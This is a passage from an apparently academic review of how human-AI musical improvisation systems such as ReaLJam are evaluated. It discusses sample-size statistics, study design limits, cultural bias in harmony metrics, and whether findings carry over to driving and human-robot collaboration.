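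Collecting more notes from the same people helps less than it seems to. Suppose twelve pianists each change key ten times, and 30% of the variation in recovery time comes from differences between pianists. For $n$ players with $m$ measurements each, and a share $\rho$ of variation between players, the number of independent measurements that would carry the same information about the average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

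Here, 120 recoveries are worth about 32 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 120 will produce $p$-values that are too small.

### What the usual samples leave out

*ReaLJam*'s performances lasted 45 seconds, and the tasks for the adversarially trained accompanist lasted one to two minutes. That was long enough to hear a recovery from a key change but too short to find out whether a partner becomes tiresome. *ReaLJam*'s musicians were jamming with an AI for the first time, and some said they liked the surprise most. The surprise may wear off once a player knows the AI's habits, but knowing them may also help the player make better music with it, so ratings from short tests could be too high or too low.

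The volunteers in *ReaLJam* came from music interest groups within the developers' institution. Such people are likely to be curious about AI and forgiving of a prototype. Experienced musicians can describe faults precisely, but they can also hide them by adjusting their own playing. Kim and colleagues found that 85% of the live music systems they surveyed were for musicians and 17% were for novices (a system can be for both). Three quarters of the systems paired one human with one agent.

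Some developers prefer performances to measurements. *Musical Agent Systems* (2025) argues that personalised improvisation systems have no well-established quantitative measures, so it prioritises showing its agents in performance. A performance can show what a skilled player and a program can achieve together. But if the performer helped build the program, the performance is little evidence of how the program would work with a stranger. Audiences also don't see the sessions that went wrong.

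Western harmony limits both the systems and the ways of measuring them. Kim and colleagues found that most systems produce music that follows its norms, and only 5% work in a traditional style. The usual harmony score sorts every note into one of twelve pitches. Du and colleagues describe the mode bayati as depending on a second note that lies between two of these pitches, so the score would round the mode's most expressive note up or down. Their system is a recent exception to the focus on Western music, but only two expert musicians judged it in playing sessions. Its main remaining weakness was keeping to the player's beat; its percussion runs at a set tempo, regardless of the soloist.

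A few studies from 2025 and 2026 followed people for longer, including a study of LuminAI in a dance class and Krol and colleagues' two-week test of a composing tool. Wang and colleagues analysed duo performances that took place over two months, and they suggest longer periods and larger groups for future work. Pollert's sessions with the robotic lamp involved groups. Each of these studies addresses one or two weaknesses, but most lack something else, such as a comparison partner or outside participants.

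### Beyond music, dance and games

Conversation, driving and physical assistance can also be tightly coupled, but they differ from improvisation in how people judge success and in the consequences of mistakes.

| Setting | What it shares with a jam session | How to tell whether it went well | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live improvisation | – | No single right result | An awkward bar |
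| Overlapping speech | Both can talk at once, and a late reply collides with the next remark | Partly, by whether the listener understood | Usually a repeated sentence |
| Shared driving | Driver and car both steer, and each adjusts to the other | The car stays in its lane and arrives safely | Injury or death |
| Carrying a table with a robot | Each feels the other push and pull | The table arrives and nobody gets hurt | Damage or injury |

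Some methods already serve more than one of these settings. In their work on streaming accompaniment, Wu and colleagues point out that recent robots also compute a short sequence of actions at a time, so they can keep moving while the next sequence is computed. If a robot arm needs a command every 20 ms and its model takes 100 ms to respond, it must have at least five commands in reserve, for the same reason that an accompanist must plan ahead. Wu and colleagues also cite the Smith predictor, an older method from control engineering that uses a model of a machine to forecast what it will do during a known delay. Forecasting a pianist is harder than forecasting a motor that follows the same physical laws on every run, because the pianist may change key in response to the accompanist's last chord.

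*ReaLJam* names spoken conversation and collaborative drawing as tasks that need the same anticipation and synchronisation. It cites a 2024 paper by Bandhav Veluri and colleagues on full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time. Their model works in short chunks and predicts what the user is about to say before choosing its own words, much as *ReaLJam*'s server predicts the pianist's next notes. The two tasks pose a similar engineering problem, but that is not evidence that musicians' preferences, such as a particular commit time, would also suit people in conversation. *ReaLJam* leaves the use of its methods in other fields to future work.

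Research on the sense of agency shows why it can be risky to apply a finding from one setting to another. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* draws on the experiment with the dot to advise designers of automated equipment. It recommends that operators keep making continuous control movements, even if the equipment doesn't fully carry them out, and that automation improve their results. Both measures may well make operators feel more in control. In a jam session, the worst that could happen is that a pianist takes credit for the AI's chords. But a driver who felt in control of a car that was ignoring half of their steering might not be ready to take over when the assistance switched off.

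The cost of errors also changes what an AI should do with the same information. Suppose it estimates a probability $q$ that its partner's last action was intentional. Let $C_y$ be the cost of yielding to an accident and $C_i$ the cost of ignoring a real intention. Yielding is better when

$$q > \frac{C_y}{C_y + C_i}.$$

If ignoring a deliberate move is as bad as following an accidental one, as might be roughly true in a jam, the AI should yield when $q$ is above 50%. If ignoring a driver's real swerve is 99 times worse than following a twitch, it should yield above 1%. For a robot holding a knife, following a slip of the hand might be 99 times worse than making the person repeat the movement, so the robot should yield only above 99%. Researchers could test a method for estimating $q$ in music and use it elsewhere, but they would have to reset the threshold for each task.

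Tests with musicians are also too small to establish safety. When a system completes a series of independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. An accompanist that handles 300 independent key changes without a serious failure could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, which would be excellent in a jam session but unacceptable in a car.

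To test whether a result from improvisation carries over to another task, researchers could vary the same property in both. For example, the same people could improvise with five artificial partners that differ only in how strongly they adapt, and also carry a table with a robot set to the same five levels of adaptation. If people ranked the five levels in the same order in both tasks, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because five levels can be ranked in 120 ways. With only two levels, the rankings would match by chance half the time.
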